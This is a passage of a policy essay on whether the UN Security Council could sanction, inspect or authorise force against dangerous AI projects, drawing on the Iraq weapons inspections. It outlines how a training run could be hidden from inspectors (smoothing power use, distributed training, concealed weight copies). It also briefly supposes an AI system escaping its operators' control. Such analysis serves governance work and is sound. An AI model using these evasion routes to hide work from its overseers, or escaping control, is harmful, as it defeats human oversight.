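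Listing only the executive who approved the sale and the subsidiary that made it might also be enough. The guidelines already encourage governments to name the individuals responsible for a company's decisions. Such a listing would spare most customers unless the executive controlled the whole company, since the freeze would then cover the company's assets too.

Veldmark could petition the Ombudsperson to get off the list. The UN Office of the Ombudsperson's *For Future Petitioners* suggests that people who admit a past association show how their circumstances have changed. Veldmark could do this by dismissing those responsible, adopting customer checks and having an outside auditor confirm both. Even a successful petition might come too late, since few software companies could survive nine months without banks or servers. The terrorist group would still have its copy of the model whatever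 happened to Veldmark.

### A company that has broken no rule

Now suppose Veldmark has sold nothing to terrorists but is training a system that its own engineers doubt they can shut down. The Islamic State and al-Qaida list would not apply, so the Council would need a new regime with its own criteria. The lists for Iran offer a partial model, because they depend on whether a company contributed to a programme, not on guilt. But the Council had first ordered Iran to suspend the relevant activities. If it listed an AI company without first setting a rule, the company could not have known what to avoid and would not know what to change.

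| | Sale to a terrorist group | Training a dangerous system |
|---|---|---|
| Existing listing criteria | Probably cover it | None |
| Main factual dispute | Who the buyer was and what the company knew | What the system might do and whether staff can stop it |
| Who has the evidence | Intelligence services and banks | Mostly the company |
| How the company could earn removal | End the association and show that it has changed | Stop, or pass a safety test |

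A sanctions criterion such as "poses a grave danger" would be very hard for a court to check, because experts could honestly disagree. Refusing an inspection that the Council had ordered would be a much better criterion, because refusal is easy to prove and the company can end it at any time.

An asset freeze might also be the wrong tool. If Veldmark could not pay its engineers and security staff, there might be nobody left to guard the model weights or keep the system contained. An order to suspend training, backed by a ban on supplying more compute, would deal with the danger more directly.

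### Does prevention excuse the lack of a trial?

The Council calls its listings "preventative in nature" and does not require a criminal charge or conviction. This makes sense because a suspect who knows that a freeze is coming can move the money first, and a trial may take years. The Court of Justice accepted much of this argument. It did not require the EU to warn a person before the first freeze, and it held in 2013 that one well-supported reason can justify a listing even if the others fail.

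But the judges also recognised that a freeze disrupts a person's life and exposes them to public suspicion, whatever its purpose. Kadi spent eleven years on the UN list without a criminal conviction, and in 2010 the General Court questioned whether such a long freeze could still count as temporary. The courts required evidence and a judge who could examine it, but not a trial. This is a reasonable balance, because the need to act early does not justify acting on an allegation that nobody can support.

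The argument for surprise is also weaker against some AI companies. Veldmark could move money or copy weights overnight, but moving a large data centre would take it more than a week. The Council could therefore order a short suspension of training and hear the company before deciding whether to list it.

To survive review in Europe, an AI regime would need at least these safeguards:

- **Criteria that a court can apply.** The resolution should describe specific conduct, such as knowingly supplying a listed group or refusing an inspection.
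- **Evidence that travels with the listing.** The proposing government should give enforcing states enough evidence to defend the freeze in court, with secret material reserved for the judges.
- **Access to national courts.** The resolution should confirm that judges may check a listing for arbitrariness.
- **An independent reviewer.** An Ombudsperson with technical advisers should handle requests, under the 2011 rule and within weeks for a company that is still operating.
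- **Protection for customers.** Essential services should continue for a fixed period under supervision.
- **An end date.** Each listing should lapse after a year unless the committee renews it on current evidence.

The end date could be too lenient, because renewal by consensus would let one member end the sanctions on a dangerous company by objecting. The Council could instead let the listing continue if the independent reviewer found that the evidence still supported it. The reviewer would probably be the hardest safeguard to obtain, since the Council has not extended the Ombudsperson's mandate to any other sanctions list since 2009.

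## Could the Council order inspections of AI facilities?

A rule that punishes an AI company for refusing inspectors depends on the Council's power to send them. The Charter does not mention inspections, but Article 41 does not limit the Council to the measures it lists. In 1991 the Council used Chapter VII to send inspectors into Iraq with wider powers than any earlier international weapons inspectors had. Iraq lost almost all its banned weapons, but the inspectors were never able to prove that those weapons were gone.

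### What the Council ordered in Iraq

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and an American-led coalition had driven it out by the end of February 1991. The Council set the ceasefire terms in the UN Security Council's *Resolution 687 (1991)* (1991), which it adopted on 3 April. Twelve members voted in favour, Cuba voted against, and Ecuador and Yemen abstained. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, any material for nuclear weapons, and the laboratories and factories behind them. The resolution laid down four steps:

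1. Iraq declares within 15 days what banned items it has and where they are.
2. Inspectors check the declaration on site and may add locations of their own choosing.
3. Iraq hands the items over or destroys them under supervision.
4. Long-term monitoring ensures that Iraq does not start again.

A new UN Special Commission, UNSCOM, was responsible for chemical and biological weapons and missiles, while a team from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was responsible for the nuclear programme. The Council's ban on Iraqi exports, mainly oil, would stay in place until the Council agreed that Iraq had finished disarming.

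In May 1991 the UN and Iraq exchanged letters on the inspectors' rights. Inspectors could enter any site without notice, copy records, interview staff, take aerial photographs and send samples abroad, according to UNMOVIC's *Summary of the compendium of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes* (2006), a history by the commission that later replaced UNSCOM. Iraq's first declarations were incomplete, so in August the Council passed resolution 707, which demanded full disclosure and unrestricted access. In October, resolution 715 approved plans for permanent monitoring. One speaker at that Council meeting called the monitoring "a new type of occupation". Iraq did not accept the monitoring until November 1993.

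### Seven years of searching

In its first declaration, Iraq listed some chemical weapons and 53 missiles, and denied having a biological weapons programme. It had kept back two thirds of its operational missiles, more than half of its chemical weapons and all its biological weapons, as the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies records. Iraq later said it had secretly destroyed them in the summer of 1991. It produced few records of the destruction, so inspectors spent years digging up fragments and counting them.

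A United Nations chronology describes repeated confrontations between Iraq and inspectors. In June 1991 Iraqi guards fired warning shots as inspectors tried to stop trucks carrying nuclear equipment. That September a team spent four days in a car park because it would not give up documents on Iraq's nuclear weapons programme. Iraq let the team leave with the documents after the Council's president threatened enforcement action.

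Once Iraq accepted monitoring, inspectors installed cameras and sensors at factories, and resident teams in Baghdad made regular visits. From 1996, under resolution 1051, inspectors also tracked imports of goods with both civilian and military uses. UNSCOM's numbered missions had reached 243 by April 1998, but the number of site visits was much higher because many missions covered several sites and the resident teams made their own visits. Its chairman, Richard Butler, told the Council in October 1997 that visiting teams had made over 170 site inspections since April and resident teams over 700.

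The UN Security Council's *Report of the first panel established pursuant to the note* (1999), by a panel under the Brazilian ambassador Celso Amorim, summarizes the results of the weapons inspections in Iraq. UNSCOM had supervised or certified the disposal of over 88,000 chemical munitions, some of them unfilled, and more than 600 tonnes of chemical agents. It had accounted for 817 of 819 imported long-range missiles. The IAEA had removed all known weapon-usable nuclear material by February 1994.

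### How the biological programme stayed hidden

Iraq included Al Hakam, its main germ weapons factory, on the list of sites it gave the UN in May 1991, and described it as a civilian plant for products such as vaccines and protein. Inspectors who visited that September noticed air defences, bunkers and a weak commercial case for the plant. But samples tested negative at the one laboratory that analysed them, and the building's safety features seemed too poor for work with dangerous germs. The inspectors were judging safety by their own countries' standards, while Iraq had accepted a higher risk of contamination. Governments also provided intelligence on suspected biological sites, but according to UNMOVIC, Al Hakam was not among them and none of them turned out to be involved.

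Import records eventually exposed the programme. Iraq had bought far more growth medium, the nutrient in which bacteria multiply, than it could explain. In July 1995 it admitted producing biological agents in bulk. The next month Hussein Kamel, the general who had run Iraq's weapons industries, fled to Jordan. Iraq then handed over a large store of documents, which it claimed he had hidden on a chicken farm, and admitted filling bombs and missile warheads with biological agents. Inspectors supervised the demolition of Al Hakam in 1996.

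Inspectors had handled some of the evidence years earlier. In October 1991 they had overseen the destruction of dozens of empty bombs made for biological agents, which they mistook for chemical bombs. In *Disarmament* (1999), UNSCOM conceded that Iraq had "very substantially misled" it for four years.

### The breakdown and the return

In late 1997 Iraq expelled UNSCOM's American staff for a week and closed eight "presidential sites" to inspectors. UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan negotiated special procedures for these sites in February 1998. Inspectors had entered all eight by 4 April, according to the UN chronology, although the Council on Foreign Relations writes that Annan exempted the sites from inspection. That August Iraq demanded that UNSCOM either declare the country disarmed or show that it still had banned items, and in October it stopped cooperating. The inspectors left on 16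 December, shortly before the United States and Britain began several days of air strikes.

UNSCOM never returned to Iraq. The Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* reported that Russia wanted to abolish it. In December 1999, Council resolution 1284 replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Iraq kept the new commission out for almost three years. In November 2002, as American forces gathered in the region, the Council adopted resolution 1441, which gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to comply.

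Inspections resumed on 27 November. In less than four months, UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites and the IAEA carried out 237 at 148 sites, according to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*. UNMOVIC supervised the destruction of 72 missiles that exceeded the permitted range and found 14 empty chemical warheads. The IAEA found no sign of a nuclear weapons programme. The inspectors withdrew on 18 March 2003, and the United States and its allies invaded two days later, claiming that earlier Council resolutions authorised the war.

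After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country with far more people than the UN inspectors had and no Iraqi government to obstruct it. It concluded in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons programme and destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. It found only a small number of old chemical munitions. It also judged that Saddam Hussein had hoped to rebuild his programmes once sanctions ended. Its findings on anthrax, which had worried inspectors most, matched UNMOVIC's conclusion that Iraq appeared to have destroyed its bulk stocks in 1991.

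### What helped the inspectors and what damaged their work

The first lesson in UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* is that inspections need united support from the permanent members, backed by military, economic and political pressure. Iraq had lost a war, and foreign aircraft still patrolled its airspace. When it barred UNSCOM's planes in January 1993, France, Britain and the United States bombed sites in southern Iraq, and the flights resumed. Oil sanctions gave Iraq another reason to cooperate, at least while it believed the Council might lift them.

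Other governments supplied what the UN lacked, including spy planes, laboratories and weapons experts. The inspectors also had time to learn how Iraq organised its programmes. They knew little about this in 1991, but by 1995 they could recognise when an explanation did not fit. Iraq halted its secret missile projects after monitoring began and resumed banned missile work only between 1999 and 2002, when no inspectors were present. This timing supports UNMOVIC's view that inspections deterred Iraq, although UNMOVIC had an interest in presenting them that way.

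UNSCOM's dependence on governments also made it vulnerable. Governments paid most of its experts, and Iraq accused it of spying for the United States. In early 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraq's military. UNMOVIC therefore put its inspectors on UN contracts, bought most of its own equipment, and accepted intelligence from governments without giving any in return. It also planned to have two laboratories test each sample and to give Iraq a portion.

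Many people had expected the inspections in Iraq to take about a year, but nobody could say when they would be finished. Resolution 687 required Iraq to account for everything, and Iraq had destroyed much of the proof. UNMOVIC calls proving a negative "a recipe for enduring difficulties and unending inspections". The permanent members increasingly disagreed about how much remaining doubt they could accept. The Amorim panel treated that as a policy judgement, because technical checks could never remove all uncertainty.

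### What AI inspectors could check

An AI inspection would also start with a declaration. The government would list its large data centres, the number and type of AI chips in each, and the companies using them. It would report every large training run, with its dates, purpose and total computation.

The Council would have to decide which training runs and groups of chips are large enough to inspect. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes detailed limits. They are strict because the institute believes that AI far more capable than humans would probably cause human extinction. Training runs above 10²⁴ calculations would be illegal, and those between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent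 of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored site. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025.

An H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second during training. At that rate, 16 chips would need about five years to reach the higher threshold, while 1,000 chips would need about a month. A country with 1,000 chips could therefore finish an illegal training run between inspections a few months apart, so the inspectors would need cameras, logs or a permanent presence.

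| Method | What it could show | How far anyone has tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales and import records | Whether declared chips match deliveries | Similar tracking worked for sensitive goods in Iraq |
| Satellite images and power use | Where large data centres are and how busy they are | In use for finding sites, but not for verifying training |
| Counting and sealing chips | Whether chips are missing or out of use | Routine for nuclear material, but untried under an AI agreement |
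| Location software on chips | Roughly where a chip is | Nvidia has built a version that customers can choose to install |
| Rerunning parts of a training run | Whether the logs are honest | Experiments on small models |
| Tamper-resistant usage records in chips | What kind of work the chips did | Proposal |

The first method is probably the most valuable, because it is how inspectors learned of the growth medium in Iraq. If a country had imported 50,000 chips and declared 40,000, inspectors would know that something was wrong even if they couldn't locate the other 10,000. Smuggled chips would be missing from the records, however, and a country that made its own chips would have no imports to compare, so inspectors would also need access to its chip factories.

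Power use is a weaker guide, because a busy data centre may be training a new model or answering questions for millions of customers. Training often makes thousands of chips work and pause in step, which makes their power use swing. But in 2025, engineers from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia described ways to smooth out these swings to protect the electricity grid, and an operator could use the same methods to hide a training run.

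Inspectors would learn more from training logs if they could test them. Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training. An inspector could pick two consecutive copies at random, repeat the calculations between them on a trusted computer and check whether the result closely matched the later copy. Researchers published experiments with this approach on small language models in 2023. Leading developers' full training runs are vastly larger, and no inspector is known to have checked one this way. The method also checks only runs that a developer has disclosed.

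*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Mauricio Baker and colleagues, 2025) examines six approaches, including security features inside chips, monitoring devices attached to them and whistleblower protection. It concludes that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI, but that most of the necessary technology has yet to be built or tested against determined cheating. Scher and colleagues likewise expect inspectors to need continuous physical access to chips until better hardware exists. The Council could order chip counts and seals almost immediately, but it could not yet rely on a chip to report accurately how it had been used.

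### What they could miss

Copied weights would be the hardest to find, since a finished model fits on a few storage drives. Iraq's biological programme posed a similar problem, because a single vial of bacteria can produce a new stock and inspectors could never account for every vial. An AI mandate should therefore not require a government to prove that no copies exist. It could require steps that inspectors can confirm, such as sealing the chips and ending the declared training run, and accept monitoring as the way to handle any remaining doubt.

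**Distributed training** would spread a run over many small sites. About sixty clusters of 16 chips would each be legal under the limits above, but together they would have nearly a thousand chips. Slow connections between the sites would delay training but might not prevent it. In late 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a language model on computers across three continents. That run suggests that a limit on the size of each site needs a further rule about linking sites, although it used only about 6 × 10²² calculations, well below the threshold of the proposed ban, and doesn't prove that a much larger run would work as well.

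Better algorithms would gradually weaken any fixed compute limit, so Scher and colleagues propose restricting some AI research as well. Inspectors would have to enforce this mainly through interviews and whistleblowers, because a researcher can develop an idea without any equipment that an inspector could count. Iraq coached its scientists before interviews, and in early 2003 UN inspectors held only 14 of the 54 private interviews they requested. A research ban would also affect thousands of people who don't want to build anything dangerous.

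Inspectors could also misread what they saw. In 1990 Iraq converted a vaccine plant at Al Dawrah to make botulinum toxin by adding little more than a few partitions. Inspectors visited it for four years and thought it was legitimate. A data centre can switch from serving customers to training models without changes to the building, so inspectors who found only commercial work would learn little about what it had been doing the week before.

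### Commercial secrets and dangerous knowledge

AI companies would have good reason to fear inspections, because training methods and model weights are among their most valuable property and an inspector's home country might have a rival company. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that the United States rejected a proposed verification method for the Biological Weapons Convention partly to protect proprietary information. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information.

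Inspections could spread dangerous knowledge as well as reduce companies' profits. An inspector who learned how to train a powerful system cheaply, or how to remove its safety restrictions, could take that knowledge home. UNMOVIC published only a summary of its history in 2006 because the full version contained details that could help others make weapons. Iraq's declaration of December 2002 raised the same problem. The permanent members received all of its roughly 12,000 pages, while the ten elected members received a version without the sensitive technical material. That limited the spread of weapons knowledge, but two thirds of the Council had to judge the declaration without seeing all of it.

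Inspectors could do most of their work without taking a model away. They could analyse logs on a computer that stayed in the building and leave with only an agreed result, such as "this run stayed below the limit". The company could also give them a cryptographic hash of the weights, a short code calculated from the file. The code would change if the file did, but nobody could rebuild the model from the code. Hashing is old and reliable, but inspectors couldn't use it to tell whether the model is dangerous or whether the company has a second one.

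These precautions would make mistakes harder to correct. UNMOVIC recommended keeping biological samples in case better tests became available, and the equivalent here would be keeping the model's weights. A copy could stay at the site under two locks, one controlled by the company and one by the inspectors. That would protect the model better than sending it to New York or Geneva, but it would leave the evidence in the suspected state's territory.

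### Inspection by order and by consent

Most arms inspections depend on the inspected state's consent. States accept IAEA visits through agreements with the agency, and members of the Chemical Weapons Convention accept routine inspections of relevant facilities. Even the United States and the Soviet Union agreed, in the 1991 START treaty, to let each other's inspectors live beside certain missile facilities and search vehicles big enough to carry a banned item. A permanent team at the gate of a data centre could check for undeclared chips in much the same way.

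Governments that invite inspectors have a reason to help them. South Africa and Libya admitted to past weapons programmes and asked for verification, and UNMOVIC notes that the inspections there went ahead without incident. But a government can withdraw its consent, sometimes over an unrelated quarrel. Russia halted inspections under New START, a successor to the 1991 START treaty, in August 2022. It suspended the treaty six months later and blamed Western support for Ukraine.

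If the Council ordered inspections, a state that refused them would breach the Charter, but inspectors would still need its cooperation to get in. After inspections in Iraq collapsed, the Amorim panel told the Council that how to obtain Iraq's acceptance was "the fundamental question", according to the Acronym Institute. Iraq had by then been under a binding order for eight years. It let inspectors return in 2002 only when it faced invasion, and few governments would want to threaten invasion to inspect a data centre.

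The United States and China could each veto an order to inspect their own facilities, so inspections there would require their consent. Scher and colleagues therefore propose that the two countries lead an agreement and check each other independently. The Council could more plausibly order inspections in a state without a veto, particularly one that hosts a data centre for a foreign company. The host's police could let inspectors into the building, but the company might keep the training logs, passwords and engineers abroad. Iraq's factories, files and scientists, by contrast, were nearly all inside the country. An AI resolution would therefore also have to require the company's home government to make the company hand over its records. If that government were a permanent member, it could veto the resolution.

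## Could the Council authorise force against an AI project?

If a government kept inspectors out of a data centre and sanctions did not persuade it to let them in, the Council's last resort would be armed force. Article 2(4) of the Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against one another. The Charter makes exceptions for force the Council authorises under Chapter VII and for self-defence under Article 51. A government can also invite foreign forces onto its own territory, so a state that had lost control of an AI system could ask for help without a Council vote.

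### Permission instead of an army

Under Article 43, all UN members agreed to supply the Council with troops, facilities and rights of passage, on terms set by special agreements. Under Article 45, they should also keep air force units "immediately available" for urgent joint action.

The Military Staff Committee tried to settle the general terms of Article 43 agreements in 1946 and 1947. The Soviet Union wanted each permanent member to contribute forces of equal size and type. The others preferred contributions of comparable value, since some had large navies and others large armies. They also disagreed about where the forces could be based and how soon they should withdraw. The committee gave up in 1948, and no state has ever signed an Article 43 agreement.

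Without such agreements, the Council cannot make a state fight, so it authorises willing states to use force, usually with the phrase "all necessary means" or "all necessary measures". The International Court of Justice accepted in 1962 that the lack of agreements did not leave the Council powerless in an emergency.

Resolution 678 of November 1990 gave Iraq until 15 January 1991 to leave Kuwait. After that, states cooperating with Kuwait's government could use all necessary means to enforce the Council's earlier resolutions and "to restore international peace and security in the area". Cuba and Yemen voted against the resolution and China abstained. The American-led coalition chose its own commanders and targets, and only had to keep the Council informed. The permission had no end date, so any permanent member could veto an attempt to withdraw it.

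In resolution 1973 of March 2011, the Council authorised all necessary measures to protect Libyan civilians from Muammar Gaddafi's forces, but ruled out a foreign occupation force. China, Russia and three other members abstained. NATO aircraft kept bombing until rebels had overthrown Gaddafi. Russia and China complained that NATO had turned the protection of civilians into regime change, while NATO governments said that civilians were in danger as long as Gaddafi's forces kept attacking them. Russia's ambassador cited Libya when Russia and China vetoed a draft resolution on Syria that October.

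Their suspicion persisted in 2026, when Gulf states proposed authorising "all necessary means" to keep ships moving through the Strait of Hormuz, which Iran had largely closed during its war with the United States and Israel. The sponsors repeatedly weakened the text, hoping Russia and China would abstain, but both vetoed it that April, as the Associated Press reported in *Russia and China veto watered-down UN resolution* (2026). China's ambassador called even the weakened draft "highly susceptible to misinterpretation or even abuse".

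The Council can also authorise force on a much smaller scale than war. In 1966 it called on Britain to stop tankers from delivering oil for Rhodesia to the port of Beira in Mozambique, by force if necessary, though Rhodesia kept receiving oil by other routes. The Council could similarly authorise navies to intercept AI chips bound for a sanctioned state. This might not achieve much, because chips are light enough to send by air, and forcing down a cargo plane is far more dangerous than stopping a ship.

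### The dispute over Iraq in 2003

The United States and Britain had no new authorisation when they invaded Iraq in March 2003. They claimed that earlier resolutions together gave them one:

1. Resolution 678 authorised force to restore peace and security in the area, which went beyond freeing Kuwait.
2. Resolution 687, the 1991 ceasefire, suspended this authority but did not cancel it. The ceasefire depended on Iraq's disarmament, so a serious enough breach would revive the authority.
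3. In resolution 1441 of November 2002, the Council unanimously found Iraq in "material breach", gave it a final opportunity and warned of "serious consequences". Iraq then failed to cooperate fully.

There was some precedent for this reading. When coalition aircraft bombed Iraq in January 1993, UN Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali said the raid had a mandate from the Council. Britain's attorney general, Peter Goldsmith, presented the revival argument to Parliament on 17 March 2003. Ten days earlier he had advised the prime minister privately that a reasonable case could be made for it, but that the safest legal course was to obtain another resolution.

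Opponents replied that the ceasefire belonged to the Council, not to individual states. In resolution 687, the Council said it would itself take any "further steps" needed. Resolution 1441 did not include the phrase "all necessary means", and it provided for the Council to meet again to "consider the situation" if Iraq failed to comply. The American ambassador, John Negroponte, assured members before the vote that the text contained no "hidden triggers". Supporters of the war pointed out that "consider" is weaker than "decide", and that the United States had refused to accept wording that required a second decision.

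The legal case against the war is stronger. The Council's permission to reverse Iraq's invasion of Kuwait was a poor basis for invading Iraq twelve years later, especially when most of the Council opposed it. The United States, Britain and Spain had sought a further resolution but abandoned it for lack of support. A Dutch official inquiry concluded in 2010 that the invasion had no adequate mandate in international law. Britain's Chilcot inquiry took no position on legality in 2016, but called the way the government had reached its legal view "far from satisfactory".

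A resolution that threatened an AI project's host with "serious consequences" could provoke the same dispute. The drafters could prevent this by stating that only a new Council decision can authorise force. Resolution 1737 on Iran similarly requires further decisions for any additional measures.

### Osirak and the strikes on Iran

States have also attacked nuclear sites without claiming a Council mandate. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that was not yet operating. Israel said it had acted in self-defence because Iraq would have used the reactor to make nuclear bombs. Twelve days later the Council unanimously adopted resolution 487, which "strongly condemns" the attack as a clear violation of the Charter. It also recognised Iraq's right to peaceful nuclear technology and to redress. The United States voted for the resolution after making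 sure it contained no sanctions.

The raid may also have backfired. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that it led Saddam Hussein to start a secret and much more determined weapons programme. A strike on a data centre could similarly persuade a government to hide its next one.

The Council reacted very differently to the attacks on Iran. Israel struck Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear facilities on 21 June, according to Security Council Report's *Emergency Meeting on the Military Escalation in the Middle East* (2026). The United States told the Council in a letter that it had acted in collective self-defence. The Council held emergency meetings but is not known to have adopted a resolution on the strikes.

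The United States and Israel began a much larger campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026, the day after Oman, the mediator between Washington and Tehran, reported a possible breakthrough. President Trump said the aim was to eliminate "imminent threats". At the Council's emergency meeting that day, the American ambassador spoke instead of a "grave and mounting danger" from Iran's missiles and nuclear ambitions, according to the United Nations' *Iran Strikes Could Trigger Wider Conflict in Middle East, Secretary-General Warns*. The difference matters legally because a danger that is still mounting usually leaves time to ask the Council for authority. Iran's ambassador said the attack met none of the criteria for self-defence. Colombia warned against "selective interpretations" of the rules, but most members avoided explicitly condemning the United States and Israel, as PassBlue's *UN Security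 Council Falls Short of Fully Condemning US-Israeli Attack on Iran* (2026) reported.

Iran responded by attacking Israel and several neighbouring states that host American bases. On 11 March the Council adopted resolution 2817, with China and Russia abstaining. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Adopts Resolution on Iran and Gulf States*, the resolution condemned Iran's attacks on six Gulf states and Jordan and determined that they were a serious threat to international peace and security. The Online Citizen's *UN Security Council condemns Iran's attacks on Gulf states and Jordan* (2026) reported that a rival Russian draft calling for a general ceasefire received four votes, with nine abstentions.

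The Council is not known to have condemned or approved the original strikes. Its silence does not make them lawful, since the United States could have vetoed any resolution criticising them. But a government considering bombing a rival's data centre would notice that the Council did not penalise a permanent member and its ally.

### Can a state defend itself against a system still in training?

Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Its literal wording lets a state respond only once an attack has begun. Many governments and lawyers also accept a right to act just before an attack. They often cite the test US Secretary of State Daniel Webster proposed after British forces destroyed an American steamboat, the *Caroline*, in 1837. Under that test, the need for self-defence had to be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".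 In 2004 a panel of former officials advising the UN Secretary-General accepted that a state could act against an imminent attack, but said that arguments for force against a more distant threat should go to the Council.

An AI project that slowly becomes more dangerous does not fit this test well. Training a model is not an armed attack, and the company doing it may not intend to harm anyone. A training run that lasts months gives other governments time to negotiate or go to the Council. Experts might also disagree about whether the finished system would be dangerous. If a government could strike whenever it feared what a rival's system might become, the United States and China could each already claim a right to bomb the other's data centres.

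The opposing argument is that imminence should depend on when the last chance to act will pass, as well as on when the harm will begin. Nobody could destroy every copy of a model that had spread to thousands of computers, so the only effective time to act might be before training ended. Scher and colleagues reason similarly in their draft agreement, writing that the scale and speed of the threat may require "pre-emptive actions". Some lawyers had already made a similar argument about terrorism. This is a serious objection to waiting for the first attack, but it holds only if someone can confidently identify the dangerous project and the last chance to stop it. A government with evidence that strong should be able to show it to other states before it strikes.

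The law would be easier to apply if a system had already begun to cause physical destruction abroad. A cyberattack that opened a dam or crashed aircraft could amount to an armed attack. But if the system had escaped its operators' control, the host government might not be responsible for the attack, so it would still be unclear whether the victim state could use force in the host country. Some states claim a right to act where the host is "unwilling or unable" to stop an attack, but others reject that claim.

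A state that acts in self-defence must immediately report its measures to the Council, and its right to self-defence lasts only until the Council has taken the measures necessary to maintain peace. Iran's deputy ambassador told a Council meeting on the Middle East that no resolution could take this right away from a state under attack (Yeni Şafak, *Iran at UN accuses US of aggression, warns of ‘decisive response’*). This claim is too strong if the Council has taken effective measures, though a resolution that merely condemns one side would hardly count as such a measure.

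### What AI proposals say about enforcement

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed banning AI systems that need more than 10²⁴ calculations to train. Governments would have to report anyone they suspected of building highly dangerous AI to the Security Council, but the draft does not specify what the Council should do with these reports. Each government would also have to test its emergency plans for halting a training run, and would carry them out itself. Parties that disagreed about the treaty would negotiate or use other peaceful means under Article 33 of the Charter. The draft has no clause on force, so an attack on a state that broke the cap would need the same legal basis as any other attack.

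Scher and colleagues go much further. Under their proposal, a government that suspects a breach first asks the other side about it, and the other side must acknowledge the question within 36 hours and answer it within five days. If that fails, the matter goes to an Executive Council that initially consists of the United States and China. The Council can order more monitoring, require a state to give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres.

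The draft treats such actions as a last resort. Except in emergencies, governments should first try measures such as trade restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. But a party with "credible evidence" may act without approval from the Security Council or the Executive Council. It must explain publicly what it is attacking and when it will stop, and the Executive Council reviews the action afterwards. The other parties promise not to retaliate against a proper Protective Action or treat it as aggression.

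States that joined this agreement have arguably consented to strikes on their own territory, although lawyers disagree about whether a state can validly do so in advance. The draft also covers states that never joined or have left. A treaty cannot remove their protection against the use of force under Article 2(4) of the Charter, and under Article 103 the Charter would prevail in a conflict between the two. Scher and colleagues cite as precedents the 1998 bombing of Iraq, the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges and the June 2025 strikes. These show that states use force against weapons programmes, but they don't solve the legal problem because none had clear authorisation from the Security Council.

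Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rivals could restrain each other without such a treaty. If one country seemed close to AI that would let it dominate the rest, the others could sabotage the project. They could start with spying and covert cyberattacks, and eventually bomb data centres. Each government would know this and hold back. The paper calls this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

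Rival governments could try to deter an AI project by threatening to sabotage or attack it, without a vote in the Security Council. Such deterrence conflicts with the UN Charter, which forbids threats of force as well as its use. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice said that a threat to use force is unlawful if carrying it out would be. Bombing a data centre would certainly count as force. Quietly corrupting a training run might not, though it could break other rules. This kind of deterrence may also be less stable than nuclear deterrence. Early-warning satellites can detect a missile launch, but a rival might misjudge how close an AI project was to success and strike too early or too late.

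### Referring a breach to the Council

An AI treaty could focus on establishing the facts and let the Security Council decide whether to use force. The agencies that oversee chemical and nuclear agreements already work roughly this way.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Executive Council of the treaty's organisation first asks a state to correct a suspected breach. In especially grave and urgent cases, it takes the matter directly to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. Scher and colleagues suggest that their AI body could escalate its recommendations in the same way.

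Nuclear inspectors report breaches to the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, who informs its 35-member Board of Governors. If the board finds that a state has not complied with its safeguards agreement, it must report this to the Security Council. No board member has a veto. In February 2006 the board voted 27 to 3, with five abstentions, to report Iran, and the Security Council imposed its first sanctions on Iran that December.

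These systems give the Council specialist evidence but cannot make it act. In 2013 the Council ordered Syria to destroy its chemical weapons and said it would impose Chapter VII measures if Syria did not comply. After investigators found that Syrian forces had dropped chlorine, Russia and China vetoed sanctions in February 2017. That April the United States bombed a Syrian air base without the Council's authorisation, in response to a sarin attack. In September 2026 the nuclear agency referred Iran to the Council for the first time in 20 years (Kossaify, 2026, *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*). A week later Russia and China vetoed the American attempt to revive expert monitoring of the sanctions.

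An AI treaty should therefore let its technical body find a breach by majority vote and set a deadline of days for referring it to the Council. The treaty should also provide penalties that do not depend on the Council. For example, if the main chip-producing countries join, they could agree to stop supplying chips to any state as soon as the body finds it in breach.

### What authorisation would add, and where it would not help

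Council authorisation would make an otherwise unlawful attack lawful, provided the attackers kept to its terms and the laws of war. It would also help them find partners. More than thirty countries, including several Arab states, joined the coalition to free Kuwait, which the Council had authorised to use force. In 2003 France and Germany refused to join the invasion of Iraq, which the Council had not explicitly authorised, and Turkey's parliament denied American troops the use of its territory. Those governments had other reasons, but a UN mandate makes it easier for a government to defend joining a war or opening its airspace.

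The Council could also limit the operation through the wording of the authorisation. A hypothetical clause might read: "*Authorises* Member States that have notified the Secretary-General to use all necessary measures, for 30 days, to disable the AI training equipment at [site], excluding any occupation of territory, and *requests* them to report to the Council every three days." The end date would prevent another open-ended mandate like resolution 678, and naming the site would make it harder to turn the mission into regime change. Attackers would still have to consider who else depended on the data centre, which might also run software for hospitals.

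A successful strike would destroy chips and delay training, but it would not destroy copies of the weights stored elsewhere. The threat of attack would also encourage operators to make such copies. Force would therefore work best against a project that still needed a large, visible cluster to finish its system.

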